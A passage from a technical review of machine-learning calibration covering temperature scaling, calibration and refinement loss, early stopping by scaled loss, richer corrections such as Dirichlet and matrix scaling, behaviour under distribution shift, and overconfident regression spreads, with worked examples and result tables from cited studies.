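$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k} e^{-g_k/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the classes other than the top one, and $g_k$ is the gap between the top logit and that of class $k$. At low temperatures, the closest rival dominates the sum. At high temperatures, the number of plausible rivals matters more. The first prediction has one very close rival and one that is almost impossible, while the second has two moderately close ones. Their order switches at a temperature of about 2.6.

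Temperature scaling can change measures that compare inputs with one another. One is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of a class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen example from outside it. *Rethinking Early Stopping* notes that temperature scaling can change the AUROC on datasets with more than two classes, while accuracy stays the same.

Temperature scaling can change a model's expected class totals even with two classes. Suppose a classifier gives cat a probability of 0.98 for 40% of photographs and 0.18 for the other 60%, so the expected share of cats is 50%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.875 and 0.319, and the expected share rises to 54%. Mattei and Loureiro warn that the totals do not have to become more even, although each prediction becomes less certain.

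Regression has no such complication when people rank inputs by predicted standard deviation. Multiplying every standard deviation by $s$ always keeps them in order.

### Calibration loss and refinement loss

The two-group example contains two kinds of loss. Better probabilities could reduce the log loss from 0.465 to 0.374, but not below that, because the model does not indicate which answers within each group are wrong. Every proper score splits in this way. Let $q$ be the prediction for an input, and let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive that same prediction. For log loss,

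$$\text{expected log loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(C \,\|\, q)\right]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(C)\right]}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

Calibration loss is the average divergence between the stated probabilities $q$ and the actual frequencies $C$. Refinement loss is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the prediction and knowing exactly how often each class follows it. For the Brier score, calibration loss uses the squared distance between $C$ and $q$ instead of the divergence, and refinement loss uses $\sum_k C_k(1-C_k)$ instead of the entropy.

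Either loss can be large when the other is zero. The forecaster who always gives the yearly frequency of rain as the forecast has no calibration loss but a high refinement loss. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 for every cat and 0.4 for every dog has no refinement loss, because its output separates the two animals perfectly. Its calibration loss is 0.51, and a temperature near zero would remove almost all of it.

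A recalibration map is a rule that replaces each prediction with another. Because it uses only the prediction, two inputs with the same prediction must also get the same corrected one. The best possible map replaces every $q$ with its $C$, which removes the calibration loss and leaves the refinement loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* proves that no map can lower the refinement loss, and that a map can raise it by merging predictions that should stay distinct. A map that never merges different predictions leaves the refinement loss unchanged. Temperature scaling is such a map, since raising the scaled probabilities to the power $T$ and normalising them recovers the originals.

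In the two-group example, the original log loss of 0.465 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0.091 and a refinement loss of 0.374. The best temperature cuts the calibration loss to 0.032 and leaves the refinement loss at 0.374. A more flexible map could remove the remaining calibration loss.

Reducing the refinement loss requires a better model. Suppose the model answers half of the questions in group B with 99% accuracy and the other, harder half with 81% accuracy, but has a confidence of 0.90 on all of them. It is calibrated, but a model with a confidence of 0.99 on the easy questions and 0.81 on the harder ones would have a log loss of 0.271 in this group instead of 0.325. The difference is called grouping loss, because it comes from giving the same prediction to inputs with different true probabilities. The rest of the refinement loss is irreducible, as it comes from randomness that the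 input does not resolve.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* uses a simple mathematical model to show how independent calibration loss and refinement loss are. In the model, a linear classifier separates two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The classifier's "expertise" depends only on the direction of its weights and determines both the error rate and the refinement loss. Its "confidence level" is the standard deviation of its logit within each class, which grows with the size of the weights. The classifier is calibrated when its confidence level equals its expertise, so the right temperature is the confidence level divided by the expertise. For example, a classifier with an expertise of 2 and a confidence level of 3 has an error rate of 16%. A temperature of 1.5 removes all of its calibration loss but leaves the error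 rate unchanged.

### Using the split to decide when to stop training

Developers often save a network after every epoch and keep the version with the lowest validation loss, a practice called early stopping. This loss is the sum of the calibration and refinement losses, which usually reach their minimums at different times. Early stopping would have rejected the later, more accurate versions of the ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 because they were overconfident, even though temperature scaling could have largely corrected this afterwards.

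*Rethinking Early Stopping* therefore recommends refining first and calibrating later. After each epoch, the developer fits a temperature on the validation set and records the log loss after scaling. When training ends, the developer keeps the version with the lowest scaled loss. The paper compares this rule with two others on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the average test log loss over ten training runs, measured after a final temperature scaling.

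| Network and dataset | Stop at lowest log loss | Stop at highest accuracy | Stop at lowest scaled log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

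The improvement over ordinary early stopping is about 3% on CIFAR-100 and close to zero on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 the accuracy hardly changed, so the gain came from better probabilities for mostly the same predicted classes. On CIFAR-10 the ResNet's accuracy also rose, from 94.6% to 95.1%.

The rule also helped on most of the study's 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and according to the paper, fitting a temperature at every epoch makes it easier to overfit a small validation set.

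Refinement sometimes stops improving before calibration does. In the paper's analysis of logistic regression, calibration loss usually reaches its minimum first when most input features are about equally informative, as seems to be the case with images. Refinement loss tends to reach its minimum first when a few useful features are mixed with many poor ones. The new rule lowers the final loss in both cases, by up to 25% in the most favourable settings.

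The log loss after temperature scaling is only an estimate of the refinement loss, because it also includes any calibration loss that the temperature cannot remove. In the two-group example, the scaled loss would be 0.406, while the refinement loss is 0.374. A developer who plans to use temperature scaling anyway can ignore this difference when choosing an epoch, because the finished model will have the scaled loss.

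### Choosing which cases to pass to a person

Many systems pass their least certain predictions to a human expert. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tests whether temperature scaling improves the choice of which predictions to pass on. The network's task was to mark each pixel in a photograph of the retina as blood vessel or background. Maganti measured uncertainty as the disagreement between 30 runs with Monte Carlo dropout and, separately, as the disagreement between the network's answers for six versions of the same image, most of them flipped or rotated.

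The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. This probability was the same before and after scaling.

| Source of uncertainty | Fitted $T$ | ECE before | ECE after | Wrong pixel ranked as more uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.20 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 72.2% |
| Flipped and rotated images | 1.35 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 88.1% |

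Scaling did not help the system defer more of its errors, but changing the source of the uncertainty estimates made a large difference. When the system deferred the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in each image, the error rate among the remaining pixels fell by 42% with dropout and by 80% with the flipped and rotated images.

The small rise in ECE is weaker evidence against scaling because the networks were already well calibrated and Maganti fitted the temperatures on only four images. Those images contain about a million pixels, but neighbouring pixels tend to share the same errors, so the pixels provide much less information than a million independent examples would.

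Maganti explains the unchanged ranking by the fact that temperature scaling keeps probabilities in order. This is correct for confidence in a two-class task, but it does not necessarily apply to disagreement between runs if a developer scales each run before comparing them. Suppose two runs give one pixel probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, and another pixel 0.95 and 0.99. The first pixel has the larger disagreement, 0.10 against 0.04. At a temperature of 3, the differences become 0.03 and 0.09, so the second pixel has the larger disagreement. One of Maganti's rules for passing on pixels also multiplies disagreement by a term that depends on confidence, so scaling could change its ranking slightly, but the effect was small in practice.

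Temperature scaling does affect a system that uses a fixed cutoff. With two classes and a temperature of 1.35, sending the expert every pixel with a scaled confidence below 0.80 is the same as using a cutoff of 0.87 on the original confidence. The expert sees more pixels than without scaling, but a developer could have selected the same pixels by moving the cutoff. Calibration still helps in choosing the cutoff, because a clinic that will accept a 5% risk of error on any single pixel needs to know which confidence corresponds to that risk.

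## Classifier errors that one temperature misses, and richer corrections

Some classifiers are still miscalibrated at their best temperature. A correction with more parameters can help, but only if the extra parameters match the cause of the error and the calibration set is large enough to fit them. Changing the training or the labels sometimes works better.

### Classes that overlap

An input does not always determine its class. A blurred photograph may be equally likely to show a husky or a wolf, and the best prediction then gives each a probability of one half. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that one temperature can fail badly on such inputs if the network has memorized its training labels.

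In the simplest example, the inputs are points on a line, and the $K$ classes come in pairs. Each class covers an interval of length 1, and the two intervals in a pair overlap over a length of $1-\alpha$, where both classes are equally likely. The proof assumes that, at every training point, the logit of the given label exceeds every other logit by more than $\log K$, and that the other logits differ from one another by at most a constant. It also assumes that the label's logit hardly changes between a training point and its close neighbours.

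This network is right to be certain where the classes don't overlap. In regions where two classes overlap, it is just as certain of the nearest training point's label, even though a new example there has the other label half of the time. The logits look the same in both places, so raising the temperature lowers confidence equally in both. It also moves most of the probability taken from the top class to implausible classes. With 100 classes, only one of the 99 lower-ranked classes is plausible in the overlap, but all 99 get similar shares.

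The loss is easy to calculate if the 99 other logits are equal and the gap between them and the top logit is the same for every input. The best temperature then makes confidence equal to accuracy.

| Share of inputs in the overlap | Accuracy | Log loss at the best temperature | Log loss of the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.99 | 0.69 |

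The ECE after scaling is zero in every row because it measures calibration only for the top class. The remaining error comes from dividing the rest of the probability among the wrong classes and from treating the two kinds of input alike.

Chidambaram and Ge's theorem gives a lower bound on the average divergence between the true probabilities and the scaled predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(\text{truth} \,\|\, \text{scaled prediction})\right] \ge c\left(1-\alpha-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\log K$$

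Here $c$ is a positive constant. The bound holds even if the developer chooses the temperature using the true probabilities, and it extends to inputs with many dimensions. The divergence of a uniform guess also grows in proportion to $\log K$, so Chidambaram and Ge call the scaled network asymptotically no better than random. Their comparison covers only the rate of growth, and in the last row of the table, the scaled network's loss of 2.99 is still well below the 4.61 of a uniform guess.

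To check that real networks resemble the ones in the proof, they trained a ResNeXt-50, a 50-layer image network, until it fitted its training labels. On CIFAR-10, the top logit averaged 14.6 on the training images and the next highest averaged 0.4. The gap is large, as the proof assumes, but these averages don't show whether all the other logits are nearly equal, which the proof also assumes. A network that gives a husky photograph a much higher logit for wolf than for teapot would lose far less when a temperature flattens its predictions.

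A richer correction could reduce the loss by learning which classes form pairs. In the 50% row, giving all the remaining probability to the partner class would lower the log loss from 1.71 to 0.56. Matrix scaling can do this because it lets each class's logit raise the logit of any other class. Lowering the loss further, to 0.35, would require distinguishing the shared stretches from the rest, and the logits contain no information about that.

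### Training on blended examples

The remedy that Chidambaram and Ge propose is Mixup, a training method from 2017. It combines two training examples $x_i$ and $x_j$ into

$$x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label of the blend gives a probability of $\lambda$ to the class of $x_i$ and $1-\lambda$ to the class of $x_j$.

Where two classes overlap, blends of examples from both fall throughout the shared region. Many training labels there are mixed, so giving one class nearly all the probability no longer minimizes the training loss. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the average divergence stays below a constant that depends on neither the overlap nor the number of classes. This bound does not guarantee perfect calibration, and the proof needs other assumptions, including wide gaps between classes that do not overlap. It also requires blends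 of $d+1$ examples for inputs with $d$ dimensions, or thousands for a photograph. They conjecture that blends of two are enough for real networks.

They tested the idea on two classes of artificial inputs. Each input was a list of 300 numbers drawn from its class's Gaussian distribution, and moving the centres of the two distributions closer together made the classes overlap more. The table gives the log loss on test data. Its first column is the error rate of an ideal classifier, which follows from the distance between the centres.

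| Unavoidable error rate | Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | Mixup with two examples | Mixup with five examples | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 33% | 3.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 47% | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The temperatures in this comparison were far from the best ones, which exaggerates Mixup's lead. A very high temperature gives both classes a probability of about one half and a log loss of 0.69, so losses of 3.73 and 4.30 mean the search stopped much too early. In the last row, equal probabilities beat every version of Mixup, and a properly fitted temperature probably would have too.

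The same problem affects their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, in which they created overlap by relabeling up to half of the training images in a class as another class. In six of the nine combinations of dataset and noise level, the scaled network had a higher log loss than assigning equal probability to every class would give. Scaling lowered the loss by 8–10% in every case. The loss is roughly proportional to $1/T$ when confident mistakes dominate it, so the fitted temperatures were probably all close to 1.1.

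A software fault is a likely cause. Chidambaram and Ge followed the implementation by Guo and colleagues, and Berta and colleagues later found that its search did not converge properly. In their benchmark of 1,365 combinations of model and data, that implementation raised average log loss by 0.028, while a sound one lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since corrected the fault.

The theorem is unaffected because it concerns the best temperature, but the experiments show only that Mixup beats temperature scaling with a badly fitted temperature. Mixup also requires retraining the network, which temperature scaling avoids.

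### When annotators disagree

Overlap also arises when people disagree about the right label. Most datasets keep only the majority's choice, which hides the disagreement. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) uses two datasets that keep all the answers. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements per sentence pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

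Dogah tested three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of the two parts of ChaosNLI. For each of these nine configurations, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another, called the oracle, to the share of annotators who chose each label. Dogah compared the two temperatures on the remaining data using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. The oracle scored better in all nine configurations, by 0.002 to 0.134, with an average gap of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentences.

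The oracle is also a single temperature, so the study shows less about the limits of temperature scaling than its title suggests. It mostly shows that majority labels are the wrong target for matching the range of human opinion. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.90 on every yes-or-no question, and 70% of annotators agree with it each time. Judged by the majority label, the model is always right, so the fitted temperature goes to zero. Fitting to the annotators' shares instead gives a temperature of 2.59, which lowers the model's confidence to 0.70.

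If a developer cannot afford many annotators per item, one label from a randomly chosen annotator is a better target than a majority vote. With shares $q_k$, the expected log loss of a random annotator's label is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

which is the same as the loss for the full set of shares. Fitting to single random answers therefore aims at the right temperature, though it needs more items to find it precisely.

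Dogah also fitted the study's two temperatures differently, one with log loss on a separate validation set and the other with the Brier score on half of the collection used for testing. This difference matters most for ChaosNLI, which consists of sentence pairs chosen because people find them ambiguous. The table gives the results for ChaosNLI's two parts, which come from the older collections SNLI and MNLI. The ECE columns compare confidence with the majority label.

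| Model and source | Accuracy | Brier score, single labels | Brier score, oracle | ECE, single labels | ECE, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 74.8% | 0.184 | 0.140 | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 71.2% | 0.206 | 0.156 | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 53.4% | 0.318 | 0.265 | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 50.1% | 0.302 | 0.169 | 24.1% | 4.1% |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 53.1% | 0.284 | 0.165 | 20.4% | 5.4% |
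| BERT-large, MNLI | 52.3% | 0.232 | 0.158 | 14.9% | 5.4% |

The oracle also has the lower ECE in five of the six rows. The temperature fitted to single labels was therefore wrong for these sentences even when judged against the majority label, so part of the gap must come from the change of data rather than from disagreement among annotators.

A more flexible correction did not narrow the gaps between fitting to single labels and fitting to the shares of annotators who chose each class. When Dogah repeated the comparison with isotonic regression, fitted separately to each class's probabilities, the gaps were just as large for images and larger for sentences.

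Dogah also suggests that the gap grows with model size, but the evidence is weak. The gap grew slightly on the SNLI part and shrank on the MNLI part. Dogah sets the MNLI results aside because accuracies of 50–53% are "near chance", although random guessing among three answers would be right only a third of the time.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, found that the two targets can conflict. They trained classifiers to recognize 28 emotions in Reddit comments, using the share of each comment's three to five annotators who chose each emotion. For a classifier that averaged the predictions of 30 sampled sets of weights, a temperature of 2.0 lowered ECE from 19.3% to 7.9% but moved the predictions further from the annotators' shares. The distance between them rose from 0.490 to 0.528, on a scale where 0 means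 identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. For an ordinary ensemble of five classifiers, a temperature of 0.69 improved both ECE and the distance. Developers therefore have to decide what the probabilities should mean before fitting a correction.

### Errors that differ by class

A classifier can be too confident about one class and not confident enough about another. These errors may cancel when an analyst looks only at the confidence of the top class. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, therefore check each class separately. A classifier is class-wise calibrated if, for every class $k$ and every probability $q$,

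$$P(\text{class is } k \mid p_k = q) = q$$

One example is a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, the confidence of its top class was close to its accuracy, and a statistical test at the 1% level found no clear miscalibration. The same kind of test firmly rejected class-wise calibration. The probabilities for one class were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class were consistently off in the opposite direction. A single temperature cannot correct both errors, because it cannot raise one class's probability and lower another's on every input.

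Their correction, Dirichlet calibration, starts from the model's own probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$. It assumes that, among the inputs that truly belong to class $j$, these predictions follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for lists of numbers that add up to 1. The logarithm of its density is a constant plus a weighted sum of the terms $\ln q_i$, and Bayes' rule then gives

$$p_j \propto \exp\left(b_j + \sum_i W_{ji}\ln q_i\right)$$

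This is matrix scaling applied to log-probabilities instead of logits. Temperature scaling is the special case in which every $b_j$ is zero and $W$ has $1/T$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries can correct particular confusions. On SVHN, for example, one large entry raised the probability of one class whenever another had a high probability, and the network confused those two classes 26 fewer times.

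With 100 classes, the formula has 10,100 parameters, the same number that made matrix scaling overfit in 2017. Kull and colleagues add a penalty on the offsets and the off-diagonal entries, which pulls the correction back towards a separate multiplier for each class. They report that, with this penalty, both Dirichlet calibration and matrix scaling often beat temperature scaling, even with 100 classes. On the wide ResNet, however, Dirichlet calibration lowered the average class-wise calibration error by only about 3% compared with temperature scaling.

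The penalty must also suit the data. Kull and colleagues recommend choosing its strength for each dataset by cross-validation on the calibration set, which is slow. Berta and colleagues instead set the strength by a rule. They apply a temperature first, so that all models' logits have a similar scale, and then fit the matrix with penalties that grow with the number of parameters and shrink as the calibration set grows. In the simplest version, the weight on the off-diagonal entries is

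$$\frac{K(K-1)}{n}$$

for $n$ calibration examples. With 5,000 examples, the weight is about 0.02 for ten classes and 2 for 100. The correction stays close to a plain temperature when data are scarce and becomes more flexible when there are enough examples.

The next table gives the average change in test loss over their 1,365 experiments on 65 tabular datasets. Negative numbers are improvements.

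| Correction | Parameters | Change in log loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 1 | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | $2K$ | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
| Vector scaling, with penalty | $2K$ | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | $K(K+1)$ | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
| Dirichlet, fixed penalty | $K(K+1)$ | −0.0089 | −0.0023 |
| Matrix scaling, with penalty | $K(K+1)$ | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

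Without a penalty, the extra parameters increased log loss overall. With one, they reduced it, and penalized matrix scaling was the only method that ranked significantly above all the others. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because Berta and colleagues used about half of these datasets to choose the default penalty settings. It also puts Dirichlet calibration at a disadvantage, because they ran it with one fixed penalty instead of tuning the penalty for each dataset.

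Penalized matrix scaling improved only slightly on one temperature for deep image networks in the earlier comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Other large corrections greatly increased the log loss. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Dirichlet calibration with the fixed penalty raised it by 0.4, and matrix scaling without a penalty raised it by 35. Berta and colleagues tried only vector scaling on ImageNet, because a full matrix would have been too large. For a DenseNet-161, one temperature lowered the log loss by 0.035. Vector scaling lowered it by 0.037 with a penalty but raised it by 0.007 without one.

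### Corrections that are not linear

Even a full matrix can be too simple. Berta and colleagues extend their quadratic correction for two Gaussian classes to any number of classes. If $x$ is the list of logits, shifted so that they average zero, the exact correction replaces the logit of class $k$ with

$$x^\top A_k\, x + B_k\, x + C_k$$

where $A_k$ is a matrix, $B_k$ a list of weights and $C_k$ a single number. The squared term allows the correction to be stronger at some confidence levels than at others. It cancels if all the classes have the same covariance, and matrix scaling is then exact. With $K$ classes, the formula has $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters, or 1,110 for ten classes and just over a million for 100. They did not try to fit it with more than two classes.

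With two classes, the quadratic formula needs only three parameters, so it is much less likely to overfit. Berta and colleagues compared it with simpler formulas on 104 tabular datasets. The average log loss fell by 0.0142 with one parameter, 0.0154 with two and 0.0181 with three. The third parameter helped only on the larger calibration sets. A single temperature with Laplace smoothing lowered the loss by 0.0167, more than the two-parameter formula did, so avoiding extreme probabilities can provide part of the benefit of a richer formula.

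Simple corrections also work better on small medical datasets. On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues obtained the lowest ECE with isotonic regression and with spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve. But on breast ultrasound, skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans, temperature scaling and a version that mixes several scaled predictions were the most reliable. The smallest of these datasets had only 780 images for training, validation and testing combined.

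### A temperature for each input

The corrections so far give the same probabilities to any two inputs with the same logits. A developer can fit a separate temperature for each known group of inputs, as in the earlier two-group example, but each group then needs its own calibration data. Dividing 5,000 examples evenly among 100 groups leaves 50 per group, too few to fit a temperature precisely.

A small neural network can instead learn to predict the temperature from the input. Mattei and Loureiro list several versions, including one from 2022 by Christian Tomani and colleagues. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) describes another in detail.

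Their method keeps the trained classifier fixed and uses its features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them, learns to place the features of each class in a Gaussian cluster. Typical examples land near the centre of a cluster, while misclassified examples tend to land far from it. For each input, the method calculates how likely its position is under each class's cluster, and a second small network turns these likelihoods into a temperature. Both networks train together on held-out data, usually in under a minute.

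The best temperature for a single calibration example is extreme. Log loss is lowest as $T$ approaches zero if the prediction is right, and at a high temperature if it is wrong. The small network can produce sensible temperatures only by averaging over similar inputs, some classified correctly and some not. Joy and colleagues explain that learning the temperature during ordinary training fails because there are almost no mistakes to learn from.

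A temperature that depends on the input uses information beyond the prediction, so it can separate easy and hard inputs with the same confidence, which no recalibration map can do. It can therefore reduce the refinement loss as well as the calibration loss, but it still can't change the predicted class.

Joy and colleagues report that the method gave two image networks a lower ECE than a single temperature did on held-out images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. But unlike a single temperature, it needs access to the classifier's internal features, and its thousands of weights can overfit a small calibration set.

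### Data that change after the fit

Any correction, large or small, depends on the data used to fit it. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) studied how well uncertainty estimates hold up when the data change, for example when photographs become blurred. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) cites that work as evidence that temperature scaling can be ineffective after such a change.

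They also found that choosing the temperature by minimizing a smoothed version of ECE instead of log loss gave lower ECE on corrupted CIFAR images at every level of corruption. This was still a single temperature fitted on clean images, so part of the earlier failure came from using log loss to choose it.

Whether a temperature fitted before the data changed still helps depends largely on whether the model was originally overconfident or underconfident. Changes in the data usually lower accuracy more than confidence. Suppose two models each lose 15 percentage points of accuracy while their confidence stays the same.

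| Model | Confidence, unscaled | Accuracy, before and after the change | Fitted $T$ | Gap after the change, unscaled | Gap after the change, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.98 | 0.85, then 0.70 | 2.24 | 28 points | 15 points |
| Underconfident | 0.80 | 0.90, then 0.75 | 0.63 | 5 points | 15 points |

The first model is still better off with its old temperature. For the second, scaling removes a caution that would have been useful later.

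Hekler and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted temperatures on clean ImageNet photographs and tested them on images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity, and on two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs collected by the original method, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 chosen because an older network misclassified them.

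Scaling still lowered the ECE of two older networks that were overconfident on changed data, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, on both sets of real photographs, though by less on ImageNet-A, the harder set, than on ImageNet-V2. For the underconfident ConvNeXt, scaling helped on ImageNet-V2 but raised the ECE on ImageNet-A. For EVA, which was also underconfident, it already raised the ECE on ImageNet-V2. Scaling generally still helped under mild corruption, at levels 1 and 2. At level 4, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points, about half the increase at level 5.

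A temperature fitted before the inputs changed can worsen ECE while still lowering log loss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large models for images of the Earth's surface under increasing amounts of artificial cloud. Scaling with a temperature fitted on clear images left ECE under cloud nearly unchanged overall, but made it worse by the fourth level of severity. Log loss was still lower with scaling at the fifth level. This can happen because making confident mistakes less confident reduces their log loss, as in the earlier two-group example.

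Changing the model helped more under heavy cloud. *Beyond Accuracy* replaced the usual final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows for inputs unlike its training data. This roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but it raised the ECE on clear images from about 3.6% to 10.8% and made training take longer.

Extra parameters help little if the developer fits them before the data changes. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, the advantage of isotonic regression and spline calibration over temperature scaling shrank as corruption increased. At the highest level of corruption, temperature scaling was better than both for the Vision Transformer.

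*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) explains this for graph neural networks, which classify items connected by links, such as papers that cite one another. In its analysis, a change in the graph multiplies the correct scale of the logits by a factor $\kappa$, and the new best temperature is $1/\kappa$. This formula predicted the best temperatures with an average error of 0.11. If a correction fitted on the old graph gives each item its own temperature, those temperatures are still set for the old scale, so the correction fails in the same direction as a single temperature.

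Separate temperatures help after a distribution shift only if the shift affects some items more than others and the correction can identify which ones. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* tried to identify the affected items from features of the graph's structure, but these were not informative enough. On corrupted images, however, Joy and colleagues report a lower ECE with separate temperatures than with a single one. Their method may work better because it measures how unusual an input is. If corruption moves an image's features away from the centre of every cluster, the small network can assign a higher temperature.

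In some cases a developer can correct for a change without new labels. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the developer can give each calibration example a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in the new data}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the calibration data}}$$

and choose the temperature with the lowest weighted log loss. In the earlier two-group example, where the groups were equally common, the best single temperature was 1.66. If the overconfident group grows to 90% of the inputs, its examples get a weight of 1.8 and the others a weight of 0.2, and the best temperature rises to 2.14.

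*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this method. The probability of each label for a given input must stay the same, and the calibration data must include every kind of input that appears in the new data. A change in class frequencies requires different weights. If the weighted fit works badly, that does not prove that the label probabilities for a given input have changed, because the estimated weights may be wrong.

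A developer cannot reweight a calibration set of clear satellite images to estimate how well calibrated a classifier is on cloudy ones. The developer then needs labelled examples from the new conditions. One advantage of a single temperature is that a few hundred examples are usually enough to refit it.

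## When the mean and the spread are learned from the same data

A regression model can be overconfident even when new cases come from the same source as its training data. If it learns its means and standard deviations from the same examples, it learns the standard deviations from errors that are too small. A spread factor can widen the predictions afterwards. But training the means and standard deviations together often makes the means worse too, and scaling cannot repair them.

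### Why training errors are too small

Fitting a mean pulls it towards the outcomes in the training data, including the random part of each outcome. Suppose an outcome differs from its true mean by noise $u$, and the fitted mean differs from the true mean by an error $e$. The squared error of the prediction is then

$$(u-e)^2 = u^2 - 2ue + e^2$$

For a new outcome, the noise has no connection with the fitted mean, so the middle term averages zero. For a training outcome, the fit has moved towards the noise. The noise and the error therefore tend to have the same sign, and the middle term lowers the squared error. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, follows a 2004 derivation by the statistician Bradley Efron to give the exact difference:

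$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y'-\hat\mu)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat\mu)^2\right] = 2\,\text{Cov}(y, \hat\mu)$$

Here $y$ is the training outcome, $y'$ is a fresh outcome for the same input, and $\hat\mu$ is the fitted mean. The covariance measures how much $\hat\mu$ moves with $y$, and it is zero if $y$ was not used to fit the model. Statisticians call the difference between the expected errors on fresh and training outcomes the optimism of the training error. The identity holds for any fitting procedure.

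Kim and colleagues work out the size of the effect for linear regression with $n$ examples, $p$ Gaussian inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right) \text{ on the training data}, \qquad \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right) \text{ on new data}$$

With 1,000 examples and 200 inputs, the expected squared error is $0.80\sigma^2$ on the training data and $1.25\sigma^2$ on new data. A standard deviation learned from the training errors is therefore 20% too small, and the reduced chi-square on new data is 1.56. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is only 2% too small.

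### Early stopping as a compromise

If a neural network outputs both a mean and a standard deviation, and the mean passes exactly through a training outcome, the network can raise the density there without limit by shrinking the standard deviation towards zero. The training loss then has no lowest value. Regier points out that a network's limited size does not prevent this, because even a small network can output the smallest standard deviation the computer can store. Networks that predict only a mean usually overfit much more mildly.

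Developers therefore rely on early stopping to keep the predicted spreads from collapsing. But the mean and the spread are at their best at different points in training. In one of Regier's training runs, the mean kept improving for 337 epochs, while the calibration of the spread on test data got steadily worse. The held-out log loss was lowest at epoch 278, so early stopping produced a model whose mean was still improving and whose spread was already too small. A separate network of similar design, trained only to predict the mean, was more accurate than the joint network was at any epoch.

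The reduced chi-square on the training data does not reveal this. Regier proves that it equals 1 for Gaussian predictions wherever the training loss reaches a minimum, provided the network can rescale all its variances together. The predicted spread then matches the training errors on average, but those errors are smaller than the ones the model will make on new data.

### Inferring hidden parameters from simulations

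Regier studied the problem in neural posterior estimation, a method for inferring the causes of an observation. Scientists often have a simulator that turns hidden parameters, such as the mass of a galaxy, into data, such as a telescope image. They draw many sets of parameters from a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing any data, and simulate an observation from each set. They then train a network to estimate the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of parameters is given an observation.

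Regier tested the network with two kinds of output, a diagonal Gaussian and a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow reshapes a simple distribution through a series of reversible steps and can represent skewed or many-peaked posteriors.

The remedy is to learn the spread from errors on examples that the mean network has not seen. A single held-out set would provide such errors, but it would leave fewer examples for training the mean. Cross-fitting gets them from every example:

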